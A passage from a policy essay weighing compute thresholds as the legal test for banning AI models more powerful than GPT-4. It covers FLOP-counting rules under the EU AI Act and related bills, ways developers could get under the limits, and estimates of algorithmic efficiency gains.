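Here C is training compute and L is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts text. The constants a, b and c come from the small runs. Because b is negative, the loss falls towards c as compute increases. In its GPT-4 technical report, OpenAI said that this curve accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most one ten-thousandth as much compute. By Epoch AI's estimate of GPT-4's training compute, one ten-thousandth is about 2 × 10^21 FLOP, far below any limit based on GPT-4. OpenAI also predicted GPT-4's success rate on a set of programming problems from runs with at most a thousandth of its compute.

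A law could therefore require a developer to submit a forecast before a large training run, and forbid the run if the model was likely to surpass GPT-4. This would partly fix the defect, but a model's loss is much easier to predict than its abilities. The smaller versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero on an arithmetic test, and performance rose sharply only at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, according to the Institute for Law and AI. Someone forecasting from runs a tenth of that size would have seen almost no sign of the ability.

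Some researchers think such jumps are partly an illusion. If a test gives credit only for a completely correct answer, a model can improve steadily for a long time before its score changes. A forecaster who measured partial progress might be able to predict the jump. Heim and Koessler accept this in principle but say that finding the right gradual measure is itself hard. They consider forecasts of capabilities "highly unreliable" because forecasters disagree so much.

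Fine-tuning and better prompting can improve a model as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would, so a forecast for the model before these improvements may be far too low. The developer also chooses the small runs and holds all the data about them, and under a ban it would have a strong reason to choose runs that predicted a weak model.

Another option is to test the model at intervals during training and stop training when it reaches GPT-4's level. The developer would then overshoot by one interval at most. But inspectors would have to be present throughout, and fine-tuning could still push a model well past the limit even if training stopped just under it.

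As long as companies elsewhere keep training stronger models, a regulator in New South Wales can use their test results to judge whether a planned local model is likely to be dangerous. Regulators under a worldwide ban would not have this advantage. Even with those results, the New South Wales regulator could not be sure that a local developer's methods would give the same result.

### Size and cost

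The number of weights is easy to know in advance, and anyone who has the file can count them, but it is a poor guide to ability. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in 2024, has 405 billion weights and would be lawful under a limit of a trillion, even though Meta trained it with about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, nearly twice Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4. A developer can make up for a smaller model by training it on more text. The developer can also bring a model that is over the limit back under it by removing some of the weights after training, often with little loss of ability.

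Cost is mainly useful for separating large companies from small ones. Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024 that renting the chips for a run of 10^25 operations would cost about $7 million, and for 10^26 about $70 million. At that rate, GPT-4 would have cost about $14 million. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said developing it cost "much more" than $100 million. The two figures measure different things because the estimate leaves out staff and earlier experiments. It also assumes a rental price that Heim and Koessler call optimistic. A company that owns its chips could calculate the cost in whatever way suited it.

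A fixed sum of money also buys more computation every year. Heim and Koessler cite research finding that computation per dollar doubles about every 2.1 years for AI chips, so a spending limit would allow four times as much training computation after a little over four years. Cost works better as a condition added to a computation threshold, as in California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024. The bill would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations only if the computation cost more than $100 million.

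### Training compute

Heim and Koessler argue that training compute is the most suitable of the available measures. A developer can calculate it before the run begins from the model's design and the amount of training data, and has to do so anyway because a large run occupies thousands of expensive chips. A cloud provider can check the figure against its own records without seeing the model or the data. With a given training method, a company that uses less compute to stay under the limit gets a weaker model.

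Their paper compares eleven measures. Training compute is the only one that a regulator can know before training and that they also rate highly for ease of measurement, resistance to evasion and outside verification. The ratings are their own "first-pass" judgements and assume that the law settles which operations to count. These features make compute particularly attractive as the test for a criminal offence, since the developer knows where the line is and can stay below it.

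The weakness of a compute threshold is that it measures danger only indirectly. More compute tends to lower the loss, a lower loss tends to bring more ability, and more ability tends to bring more risk. None of these links is exact, which is why Heim and Koessler call compute a "very crude proxy for risk". Suppose, for illustration, that each link had a correlation of 0.8, which would be strong, and that each quantity depended only on the one before it. The correlation between compute and risk would then be 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.5.

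The link has probably weakened since they wrote. They expected later improvements to a model to be gradual and the initial training run to remain the main source of its ability. A few months later, OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which owe much of their advantage over other models to training after the initial run and to longer computation when they answer. A developer can lengthen that computation without using any more training compute.

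Researchers have proposed a measure called effective compute, which corrects for improvements in methods. It expresses a model's performance as the compute needed to reach it with the methods of an earlier date, for instance "four times GPT-4". This seems close to the intended meaning of "more powerful than GPT-4". But the result depends on which performance test the regulator uses, and nobody can calculate it reliably until the model is finished. Heim and Koessler recommend against using effective compute in law for now.

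### What should follow from crossing the line

Heim and Koessler propose that regulators use compute as an initial filter, not to decide what a developer may do. A developer that crossed the threshold would have to notify the government and test its model, and the test results would determine which safeguards it needed. They want regulators to base only light, reversible duties on crude measures such as compute, and to reserve burdensome or irreversible ones for measures that track risk more closely. They also think stricter requirements should come with a higher compute threshold, so that fewer models are affected.

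The Institute for Law and AI reaches the same conclusion in an article that describes a compute threshold as "a filter and a trigger for further scrutiny". Heim co-wrote that article too, so it is not an independent second opinion. The article lists a pause on frontier development among the policies that a compute threshold could make clearer, and mentions proposals for an upper limit above which nobody could train a model except under narrow exceptions, so it does not reject a ban outright.

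The EU's AI Act uses a compute threshold mostly to select models for closer scrutiny. The law presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses "systemic risk", and its developer must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The developer can try to show that the model does not pose such a risk. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938), a bill introduced in the U.S. Senate, would go further by requiring developers to take part in a federal testing programme before deploying a model trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers that did not take part would be fined at least $1 million a day. The bill does not require a model to pass the tests, but developers would have to give the government any information it requested.

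Under other proposals, the threshold alone would determine what is banned. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil published a draft treaty in 2023 that would forbid training above an agreed amount of compute. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US non-profit that expects superintelligence to cause human extinction if anyone builds it soon, published another in 2025. Anthony Aguirre's cap, described earlier, takes the same approach. The Center for AI Policy, a US advocacy group, proposed a middle course in a 2024 model bill, which would require developers of high-compute models to submit a safety plan and get a permit before training.

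| Measure | Date | Threshold (operations) | Consequence above it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 | October 2023 | 10^26 | Notify the government and share safety test results | Revoked January 2025 |
| Miotti and Wasil's draft treaty | November 2023 | To be agreed | Training forbidden | Proposal |
| Center for AI Policy's model bill | 2024 | Several tiers | Permit needed before training in the higher tiers | Not enacted |
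| EU AI Act | June 2024 | 10^25 | Notify, test, reduce risks, report incidents | In force |
| Aguirre's cap | March 2025 | 10^27 | Training forbidden | Proposal |
| California's SB 53 | September 2025 | 10^26 | Publish safety information, report incidents | In force since January 2026 |
| S. 2938 | September 2025 | 10^26 | Take part in federal testing before deployment | Not enacted |
| MIRI's draft agreement | November 2025 | 10^24 | Training forbidden | Proposal |
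| New York's RAISE Act | December 2025 | 10^26 | Publish safety plans, report incidents | Takes effect January 2027 |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | September 2026 | 10^25 | Training paused until federal rules exist | Before Congress |

No threshold already in force bans training a model. The 2026 bill would, but it is unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

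None of the compute limits matches GPT-4 either. On Epoch AI's estimate, a limit of 10^25 is about half of what OpenAI used, so it would make training GPT-4 again illegal. A limit of 10^26 would allow about five times as much compute as GPT-4 used. Most of the harshest consequences also apply at the lowest limits, the reverse of what Heim and Koessler recommend. Supporters of a low limit want a margin because better training methods let developers do more with the same compute, but the margin also means the law forbids more harmless models.

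### Errors above and below the line

Any compute threshold will cover some models that pose little danger. In 2023 the US company Inflection AI reported training Inflection-2 with about 10^25 FLOP. The model scored 79.6% on MMLU, well short of GPT-4's 86.4%. A ban at that level, meant to stop models more powerful than GPT-4, could have stopped a clearly weaker one. An inefficient training run uses compute without producing much ability, and a developer that removed all dangerous biology from its training data would face the same threshold as one that had not.

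Other models are dangerous with far less compute. When researchers reversed the goal of MegaSyn, an AI tool for designing drugs, so that it looked for toxic molecules, it found tens of thousands of candidates in under six hours. These included known chemical weapons and new compounds that it predicted would be at least as deadly. The 2023 US order tried to address such tools by setting a second threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. A ban limited to general-purpose models would not cover them. If it relied on a compute threshold, it would also miss general-purpose models that had overtaken GPT-4 with less compute.

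The consequences of these errors depend on what the law does. If a harmless model crosses the threshold, a reporting rule means its developer spends some time filling in a report, but a ban deprives society of the model and whatever good it would have done. A ban gives no more protection than a reporting rule against a dangerous model trained with too little compute to cross the threshold, because both leave it lawful.

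Whether a ban is better than scrutiny depends heavily on how good the tests are. Suppose that a share d of the models above the line are dangerous, that each dangerous one would cause a loss L if nobody caught it in time, and that each harmless one would bring a benefit B. If tests miss a share m of the dangerous models, society loses d × m × L per model on average under scrutiny, leaving aside the cost of testing. Under a ban, it loses (1 − d) × B. If one model in a hundred is dangerous and L is a thousand times B, the two losses are about equal when tests miss 10% of the dangerous models. If tests miss only 1%, the loss under scrutiny is about a tenth of the loss under a ban. If they miss half, it is about five times as large.

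Nobody knows the real values, but the calculation shows where the two sides disagree. An advocate of a ban can say that m is high, because Heim and Koessler's proposal relies on tests they describe as immature, and because m has to include models that do harm before testing is complete. An opponent can say that d is very small, because a ban at GPT-4's level covers so many ordinary models.

Advocates can also point out that a crude measure often decides whether something is illegal. In New South Wales most drivers commit an offence if their blood alcohol concentration reaches 0.05, even if they are driving well. People accept this because a clear limit is easy to obey and enforce, and because waiting for proof of danger would mean waiting for crashes. This seems a good answer to the claim that a proxy can never justify a prohibition. It is weaker support for any particular number, though,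 because governments set alcohol limits using decades of crash data, and no similar data connect 10^25 FLOP with harm. A standing ban would also stop a harmless model permanently, whereas a driver over the limit can wait a few hours.

### Mixed definitions

Several proposals combine measures to reduce these errors, and which models they cover depends on how they combine them. PauseAI, an international campaign group, wants to ban training general AI systems more powerful than GPT-4 until their safety can be guaranteed. Its proposal has counted a model as more powerful if it has more than 10^12 weights, used more than 10^25 FLOP in training, or is expected to exceed GPT-4's capabilities.

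Because a model needs to meet only one of these conditions, a developer can't avoid the ban by shrinking the model or finding a more efficient method. But the definition also covers harmless models that meet any of the three. The last condition is the main one that covers efficient low-compute models, and it is the hardest to enforce. Legislators would have to specify whose expectation counts, and a developer could claim to have been surprised. A prosecutor would probably have to rely on internal forecasts and emails.

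A test that requires a model to meet every condition covers fewer models. SB 1047 combined a compute threshold with a cost threshold, which excluded large training runs that had become cheap. This would be a serious gap in a ban, since a powerful model that is cheap to train is easier for others to reproduce.

A third approach combines a compute threshold with official discretion. The European Commission can designate a model below the 10^25 FLOP threshold as a systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models above it. The Campaign for AI Safety's New South Wales submission paired a limit of 10^23 FLOP for government use with a minister's power to ban named technologies. A minister could use that power to ban a system like MegaSyn, which uses too little compute for any sensible limit to cover.

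If a ban on creating AI lets a minister decide which technologies it covers, the minister can name only methods or kinds of model that have already appeared elsewhere. The law would also have to describe a banned technology by what it does, because a developer can easily change a product's name. The main advantage of a compute threshold was the certainty it gave developers, and they would have much less of it if a minister could make new conduct criminal by announcement.

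S. 2938 would let the Secretary of Energy propose a new definition to replace 10^26, but it would take effect only after Congress passed a joint resolution approving it. This requirement protects developers from sudden changes, but it also slows updates to the definition in a field where the leading models change every few months.

Giving officials discretion is safer if they can use it only to grant exemptions. A law could forbid training above a fixed amount of compute and let a regulator exempt a particular run if the developer showed beforehand that the model would be safe, for example because the developer had removed dangerous material from the data. The prohibition would remain clear, and some harmless models could go ahead. The developer would still have to rely on forecasts and evidence from smaller models, so the regulator would probably grant few exemptions until those methods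 improved.

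## Counting the computation that goes into a model

A limit of 10^25 FLOP is imprecise until the law specifies how to count the operations. Developers use two standard methods. One calculates the total from the model's design and the amount of training data, and the other from the chips used and how long they run.

### Counting from the model

For a large language model, a short formula gives a good approximation:

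C ≈ 6 × N × D

C is training compute, N is the number of weights the model uses for each token, and D is the number of tokens in training.

The 6 is the number of operations per weight per token. To make a prediction, the computer multiplies each weight by a number and adds the product to a running total, which takes two operations. Training then works backwards from the error in the prediction. At each layer, it calculates how to change the weights and how much of the error to pass back to the layer before. Each of these two calculations takes about as much arithmetic as the prediction, so together they add four operations.

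OpenAI trained GPT-3 on 300 billion tokens, so the formula gives 6 × (1.75 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^11), or about 3 × 10^23 FLOP. To stay under the Campaign for AI Safety's limit of 10^23 FLOP for government use, a model of GPT-3's size could have been trained on only about 95 billion tokens, less than a third of what OpenAI used.

Developers now train even tiny models on far more text. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) list a model with 600 million weights, about 1/300 as many as GPT-3. Training it on 36 trillion tokens took 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP, so New South Wales agencies could not have used it either.

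Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 15.6 trillion tokens, so the formula gives 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13), or about 3.8 × 10^25 operations. The formula leaves out the arithmetic for comparing tokens with one another, which grows with the length of the text. *Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* (Erben, Negele, Heim and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research service, reports a detailed count of 4.06 × 10^25 for Llama, so the formula's result was only about 6% too low.

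### Counting from the chips

The second method multiplies four numbers:

C = number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

Peak speed is the most operations a chip can perform per second. Utilisation is the share of that speed the chip achieves in practice, which Erben and colleagues put at 20% to 60% for language models. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or for the result of an earlier calculation.

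Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took 2 × 10^25 operations. Nvidia's H100 chip has a peak speed of about 10^15 FLOP/s, so 10,000 of them at 40% utilisation perform 4 × 10^18 operations a second and would reach that total in about 58 days. At 20% utilisation they would need 116 days, and at 60%, 39 days.

The *Issue Brief* from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, accepts both methods but calls the formula more precise and often preferable. Erben and colleagues mostly favour counting from the chips, because the developer does not have to reveal the model's design. But chip records show how much arithmetic took place, not what it was for, so if a statute excludes some kinds of work, the developer has to use the formula or keep the excluded work on separate machines.

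The Frontier Model Forum and the European Commission both exclude recomputation. To save memory, developers often discard intermediate results and calculate them again when needed. Counting a full repeat of the prediction step would add two operations per weight, raising the 6 in the formula to 8. A model at 8 × 10^24 FLOP would then count as 1.07 × 10^25, over a 10^25 limit, although it would be no more capable.

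### Experiments and failed runs

Before the main run, developers carry out many smaller experiments, and sometimes a large run fails. The European Commission excludes safety testing, as well as exploratory work that improves the model only through what people learn from it. But if a developer starts a new run from the weights of an old one, the old run counts. Erben and colleagues would also exclude abandoned branches of development. If every experiment counted, the limit would apply to a company's research as a whole instead of to each model.

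These rules suit the EU because its duties apply mainly to models that companies put on the market. A ban on creating models would also have to cover a developer who trains past 10^25 operations, dislikes the result and deletes it. There would be no finished model whose compute could be counted, but a dangerous one might have existed for weeks. The statute would need to limit the compute in each run as well as the total used to make each finished model.

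The total also keeps growing after the main training run, because the Commission treats a developer's later training of its model as part of the same model's life. Under a ban with that rule and a limit of 10^25 FLOP, a developer that had used 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP would have 5 × 10^23 left for all future updates. Erben and colleagues estimate that one stage of Llama 3's later training, in which the model learned from example answers, took about 3.5 × 10^23 FLOP.

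### Synthetic data and reinforcement learning

Developers increasingly train models on synthetic data generated by other models. Generating a token takes two operations per weight, fewer than training on one, because the model doesn't have to work back from an error. The European Commission counts this computation toward the 10^25 threshold unless the data is publicly accessible, because developers may be unable to distinguish public synthetic data from other public data. If a model writes 100 samples and the developer keeps the best ten, the computation for all 100 counts.

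A hypothetical project shows how much the rule can matter. A developer trains a model with 100 billion weights on 13 trillion tokens. An earlier model of the same size generated 15 trillion tokens, and the developer added the best tenth of them to the training data. Failed experiments used another 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP.

| What the law counts | Total FLOP | Position against 10^25 |
|---|---|---|
| Final training only | 7.8 × 10^24 | Below |
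| Final training and the synthetic data kept | 8.1 × 10^24 | Below |
| Final training and all synthetic data generated | 1.08 × 10^25 | Above |
| All of the above and failed experiments | 1.23 × 10^25 | Above |

Every row describes the same model. Under the Commission's rules, the third total applies, but it would drop to the first if the developer published the data it had generated. A company might be reluctant to give its data to competitors, but under a ban, publishing it could be the easiest way to stay legal.

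Erben and colleagues recommend not counting the computation used to generate reusable synthetic data, because a company can buy such data as easily as generate it and an inspector would struggle to trace its origin. They acknowledge that the AI Act's explanatory text lists synthetic data generation among the activities that count, so their recommendation is hard to reconcile with the law.

Reinforcement learning is harder to leave out of the count. A model makes many attempts at a task, and the training procedure adjusts its weights to favour whatever scored well. The attempts can take far more computation than the adjustments. For AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go by playing against itself, Erben and colleagues put the search for each move at about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP and the training on that move at about 10^11. A law that counted only changes to the weights would have left out more than 99%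 of the computation.

They would count the attempts because these depend on the model's state at that moment and are of little use for training a different model. The Commission seems to require the same for the 10^25 threshold, since its general rule is that developers should count all compute that contributed to a model's capabilities. But for models below the systemic-risk category, the Commission counts only compute that contributes directly to changes in the weights. It also excludes the training of reward models, the separate models that score the attempts.

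The choice matters more as developers shift work to the later stages of training. According to Erben and colleagues, the Chinese company DeepSeek used about 20% of the compute for its reasoning model R1 in these stages. If an initial run of 8.5 × 10^24 FLOP made up 80% of a project's compute, the total would be 1.06 × 10^25 FLOP. The law would ban this project only if it counted the later stages too.

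### Number formats and inactive weights

A computer can store each number in a model with more or less precision. Halving the bits used for each number typically doubles the operations a chip can perform per second, so the H100's peak speed is about twice as high with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones. An inspector who assumed the wrong one of these formats would miscalculate the total computation by a factor of about two.

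The European Commission counts all operations equally, whatever their precision. This is a reasonable rule for a ban too, since Erben and colleagues report that models trained with the same number of operations in 32-bit and 16-bit formats differ only slightly in performance. If the law counted a low-precision operation as half an operation, developers could double their training compute by switching format.

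The rule is less clear for experimental models that use one-bit weights and replace most multiplications with additions. Erben and colleagues suggest that the 6 in the formula could fall to 0.16 for such a model, which would make a run as large as GPT-4's count as only about 5 × 10^23 FLOP. The 0.16 figure is doubtful because they derived it from energy use rather than the number of operations. Still, a statute that mentions only "floating-point" operations might not cover this arithmetic. The 2023 US executive order avoided the problem by including integer operations.

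Many large models activate only some of their weights for each token. A model with a trillion weights might use 50 billion at a time. Training it on 20 trillion tokens would take 6 × 10^24 FLOP under a law that counts only active weights, and 1.2 × 10^26 under one that counts them all. Erben and colleagues recommend counting only active weights. The Commission's general method gives the same result because it counts the operations actually performed, and inactive weights add none. However, counting only active weights gives developers under a ban a reason to build models of this kind.

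### Further training of an imported model

Someone in New South Wales who wanted a model stronger than GPT-4 could start with an open-weight model from abroad. Training Llama 3.1 405B on another billion tokens would take about 2.4 × 10^21 FLOP. A ban with a limit of 10^25 FLOP would make this illegal if it counted all the computation behind the resulting model, because Meta used nearly four times that much to train the original. If the ban counted only the computation done locally, the project would be thousands of times below the limit.

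The EU's rule falls between these two. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies somebody else's general-purpose model takes on a provider's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. For Llama 3.1 405B, a third is about 1.3 × 10^25 floating-point operations. If the company doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it, the threshold is a third of 10^25 for models in the systemic-risk category and a third of 10^23 for others.

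The Commission chose a relative threshold because the same modification takes more compute on a larger model. A spokesperson told The Stack that many European businesses modify existing models, and that those making small changes should not carry all the duties.

If a ban used the one-third rule, a local company could add 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP to Llama 3.1 405B, even though a 10^25 limit would stop it from training a new model with that much computation. Several companies could also modify a model in turn. If three of them each added 30% to the computation already in the model they received, the total would more than double without any of them crossing the one-third threshold.

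A limit set at a third of the original compute is also a poor guide to how much a model has improved. Erben and colleagues cite an experiment in which fine-tuning raised a small model's score on a school mathematics test from 45% to 68%, using about 2% of the original compute. The test was narrow, so the model may not have improved much at anything else. Still, a legislature that wanted to prevent dangerous modifications would need a much lower limit, which would start to cover ordinary business and university projects.

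### Merged and distilled models

Developers can also combine the weights of several finished models. The European Commission counts the compute that went into all the combined weights. Erben and colleagues recommend the same when the weights are averaged, but they count any shared starting model only once. They recommend counting only the largest component when a developer instead makes several models into parts of a larger one that activates a few parts at a time, because they think this mostly pools abilities the components already had.

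Under a ban this exception would be risky. Ten component models of 9 × 10^24 FLOP each would count as 9 × 10^25 FLOP under the Commission's method, but as 9 × 10^24 if the law counted only the largest. Erben and colleagues acknowledge that developers could use their method to hide compute. They had seen no evidence that this would become common, but they were writing about a law that imposes extra duties above the threshold, and developers would have much more reason to hide compute under a ban.

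Distillation, in which a developer trains a "student" model on the outputs of a "teacher", requires a similar decision. Training a student with eight billion weights on 15 trillion tokens takes about 7 × 10^23 FLOP, far below a limit of 10^25. If training the teacher took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP and that compute also counts towards the student, the student's total is nearly four times the limit.

The Commission decided that a developer must count the computation used to generate the teacher's outputs if those outputs are not publicly accessible, but not the computation used to train the teacher. Otherwise every developer would need to know the history of every model that had contributed to its data. Much public text now comes from AI models, so most new models would inherit some computation, and nobody could say how much. The rule is workable, but it means that a company under a ban can lawfully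 train on the outputs of a foreign model that it could not lawfully have trained itself.

### The EU rules in practice

The European Commission originally proposed 10^22 FLOP as the level above which it would normally consider a model general-purpose, but raised this during consultation to a final 10^23 FLOP, according to Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice*. The Commission explained that several of its original examples were models that academic groups and non-profits had trained purely for research, and did not represent the models the law was meant to cover. A legislature that based a ban on a handful of examples could also set its threshold too low, with worse consequences for researchers.

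As well as meeting the computation criterion, a model must be able to generate language, or to produce images or video from text. A model that can only transcribe speech is not general-purpose, even if it was trained with 10^24 FLOP. A ban on general-purpose AI would need a similar exception, or it would also cover large weather models and chess programs.

The 10^23 criterion was still in place in July 2026, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026). The Commission's power to impose fines began only on 2 August 2026, a year after the duties themselves, so there were no enforcement cases in the counting rules' first year. The Commission also expected few companies to reach the one-third threshold at first. The rules have therefore hardly been tested against developers with a strong reason to dispute the count.

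### How accurate the count is

Even when everyone agrees on what to include, the total is an estimate. The European Commission accepts any method that the developer believes is accurate to within 30% of the figure it reports. A developer could therefore report 9 × 10^24 FLOP in good faith when the true total was 1.17 × 10^25. A model with a reported total between about 7.7 × 10^24 and 1.43 × 10^25 FLOP could be on either side of the 10^25 threshold. This uncertainty is tolerable when crossing the threshold means the developer must notify the Commission, but a criminal court would probably have to give the developer the benefit of the doubt, which would raise the effective limit.

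Erben and colleagues compared the two standard methods on 23 models whose developers had published enough information for both, and found that the results differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average. They want developers to report both figures and regulators to use a mean of the two, but the main text of their study specifies the geometric mean and the annex specifies the harmonic mean. If one method gives 8.5 × 10^24 and the other 1.2 × 10^25, the geometric mean is 1.01 × 10^25 and the harmonic mean is 9.95 × 10^24, so a ban on models above 10^25 would cover this model only if regulators used the geometric mean.

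A statute could prevent such disputes by writing one formula into the offence and listing which computation counts. A developer would then break the law if the formula's result exceeded the limit, even if a more detailed calculation gave a lower figure. This would restore much of the certainty that makes compute attractive as a legal test, but legislators would have to revise the list as training methods changed.

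Outsiders' estimates are much less certain, because few developers publish the necessary details. OpenAI reportedly trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips, each capable of up to roughly 3 × 10^14 FLOP/s. Erben and colleagues say that leading training runs usually last two to four months. The total would range from about 8 × 10^24 FLOP, with 20% utilisation for 60 days, to about 4.7 × 10^25 FLOP, with 60% utilisation for 120 days. Epoch AI's estimate lies within that range, but someone who knew only the number and type of chips could not tell whether GPT-4 itself had exceeded 10^25 FLOP.

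## How a threshold set at GPT-4 has aged since 2023

If a legislature had set the threshold at GPT-4's training compute in 2023, it would have been just above every model on the market. Since then, developers have trained dozens of models with at least that much compute, so the ban would now cover many ordinary products. Training methods have also improved, so developers can match or beat GPT-4 while staying below the threshold.

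### Models above the line

GPT-4 was the first model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. By mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 models at that scale from a dozen developers, and another 22 that it could not rule out. The list includes GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all ordinary commercial products. It also includes models from Mistral in France, ByteDance in China and the Saudi oil company Aramco.

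Many of these figures are rough. When a developer published too little, Epoch AI estimated the model's training compute from its test scores. When Epoch AI tested this method on models whose training compute it already knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, so a model listed at 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP could easily be above or below the threshold.

The count also depends on whether the law sets its threshold at 10^25 FLOP or at GPT-4's own total. Epoch AI gives computation figures for 25 of the 33 models. Fourteen used more than GPT-4, and nine used less but still reached 10^25 FLOP. One of the nine, Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, used about 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP. It ended GPT-4's lead on Epoch's capabilities index in February 2024, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. The lead has changed 17 times since then, and the median model has held it for about seven weeks.

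Forecasters expect the number of models above the threshold to grow faster each year. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, projected the industry's total computing power and divided it among large and small models in the same proportions as in recent years. They expect between 103 and 306 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, with a median of 165. For 10^26 FLOP, the range is 45 to 148. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) forecasts about 30 models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 and 235 by 2030, though the 2030 figure ranges from 61 to 528 depending on assumptions about investment. Both forecasts rely on a database of notable models, so they probably miss many less prominent ones.

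The largest training runs now use far more computation than GPT-4's did. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that they have probably passed 10^26 FLOP and that training computation for the biggest models has grown about fivefold a year. Epoch AI estimates that xAI used 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP to train Grok-3, released in February 2025, about 22 times as much as OpenAI used for GPT-4.

### The same ability for less computation

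Algorithmic efficiency improves when developers find better training methods or better data. If the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of g each year, then after t years it is

C(t) = C0 / g^t

where C0 is the original amount. Taking 2 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4 in March 2023, the formula gives the following amounts for a model of equal ability.

| Years after GPT-4 | g = 3 | g = 6 | g = 10 |
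|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 × 10^25 | 2 × 10^25 | 2 × 10^25 |
| 1 | 6.7 × 10^24 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 2 × 10^24 |
| 2 | 2.2 × 10^24 | 5.6 × 10^23 | 2 × 10^23 |
| 3 | 7.4 × 10^23 | 9.3 × 10^22 | 2 × 10^22 |
| 4 | 2.5 × 10^23 | 1.5 × 10^22 | 2 × 10^21 |

A cluster of 512 H100 chips at 40% utilisation performs about 2 × 10^17 operations a second and would need just over three years to repeat GPT-4's training. After four years of progress at g = 3, it could train an equally capable model in two weeks, and at g = 6 in about 21 hours. At the rental price that Heim and Koessler assumed, the two-week run would cost about $175,000, which a small company could afford.

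The 2026 bill's limit of 10^25 FLOP gives only a brief margin. Developers could match GPT-4 with that much compute after less than eight months at g = 3, and after less than four at g = 10.

### Estimates of g

For some time the standard estimate of g was 3. It came from a 2024 study that covered language models released between 2012 and 2023 and considered only the initial training run. More recent estimates are higher.

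Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined the results of 38 tests into a single scale of ability. They then related a model's ability A to its training compute F:

A = k × ln(F) + b

Here k measures how much ability models gain from more compute with the same methods, and b measures the quality of the methods. To find k, the researchers used three generations of Meta's Llama models, with four models in each, because the models in a generation share a training recipe. The average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so g is e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

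This result depends heavily on which Llama models the researchers use. g is about 4 with Llama 2 alone and about 20 with Llama 3.1. If extra compute adds little ability, better methods must account for more of the progress, so a small change in k makes a large difference to g. Allowing for this and other uncertainty, the researchers give a range of 1 to 50.

In MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), Aaron Scher used an index that averages ten tests. For each level of the index, he found the models that had reached it with less compute than any earlier model and fitted a line through them. The median result was a 16-fold fall each year in the compute needed to reach a given level, and an average weighted by his own judgement was nearly 60-fold. MIRI wants a very low limit on training compute, and a faster fall makes the case for one more urgent.

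GPT-4 scored 21.5, so the most relevant trend for a ban at GPT-4 is the one for scores of at least 20. MIRI found that the compute needed to reach that level fell by a factor of 8.6 a year between March 2023 and July 2025. That is much closer to the estimate by Ho and colleagues than the headline factor of 60 is.

Rohin Shah, a Google DeepMind researcher and one of Ho's co-authors, objected that Scher's method gave rates from about 1.2 to more than 19,000, depending on the level and the data used. He also thought it overstated progress because developers increasingly train models to do well on the tests. But he agreed that 3 was too low a rate for the fall in compute needed to match an existing model. He and Scher made similar forecasts for the following year. Scher expected the compute needed to match one DeepSeek model to fall about 20-fold, and Shah expected about 13-fold.

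In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho later reviewed the evidence and gave a best guess of 10, with an 80% chance that the true value is between 2 and 50. He said his answer might change from day to day. His review, his earlier paper and Scher's analysis all use Epoch AI's compute estimates, so their rough agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

The estimates differ partly because some measure how quickly developers catch up with an ability that already exists, while others measure how quickly better methods improve the leading models. Catching up is easier than developing the ability first, because later developers can learn from the first model's outputs and already know that the goal is possible. The catch-up estimates apply to a ban at GPT-4's level, since OpenAI demonstrated that ability in 2023. The other estimates are more useful for predicting what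 the leading models will do next.

The gains may also depend on the size of the training run. Gundlach and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM. According to Epoch AI's account of their experiments, the transformer needed 6.3 times less compute in a run of 10^15 FLOP and 26 times less at 3 × 10^16. Extending these trends to 10^23 FLOP, they concluded that the switch to transformers and a better balance between model size and the amount of training text could explain most of the progress between 2017 and 2023.

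If that is right, much of the measured improvement came from using good methods in ever larger runs. A ban that kept runs small would then also slow the progress that erodes its threshold. But Gundlach and colleagues' largest experiments used about 10^18 FLOP, so their conclusion extrapolates the trend by five orders of magnitude. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* puts the transformer's advantage at only 10 to 50 times in large runs. Ho also notes that models improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, and he attributes this mainly to better data.

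### Models that beat GPT-4 below the line

A limit of 10^25 FLOP no longer prevents developers from surpassing GPT-4, as several models show. For example, in September 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, which Epoch AI estimates took 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train, less than a fifth of GPT-4's total. It scored 65.9 on the index that MIRI used, about three times GPT-4's score.

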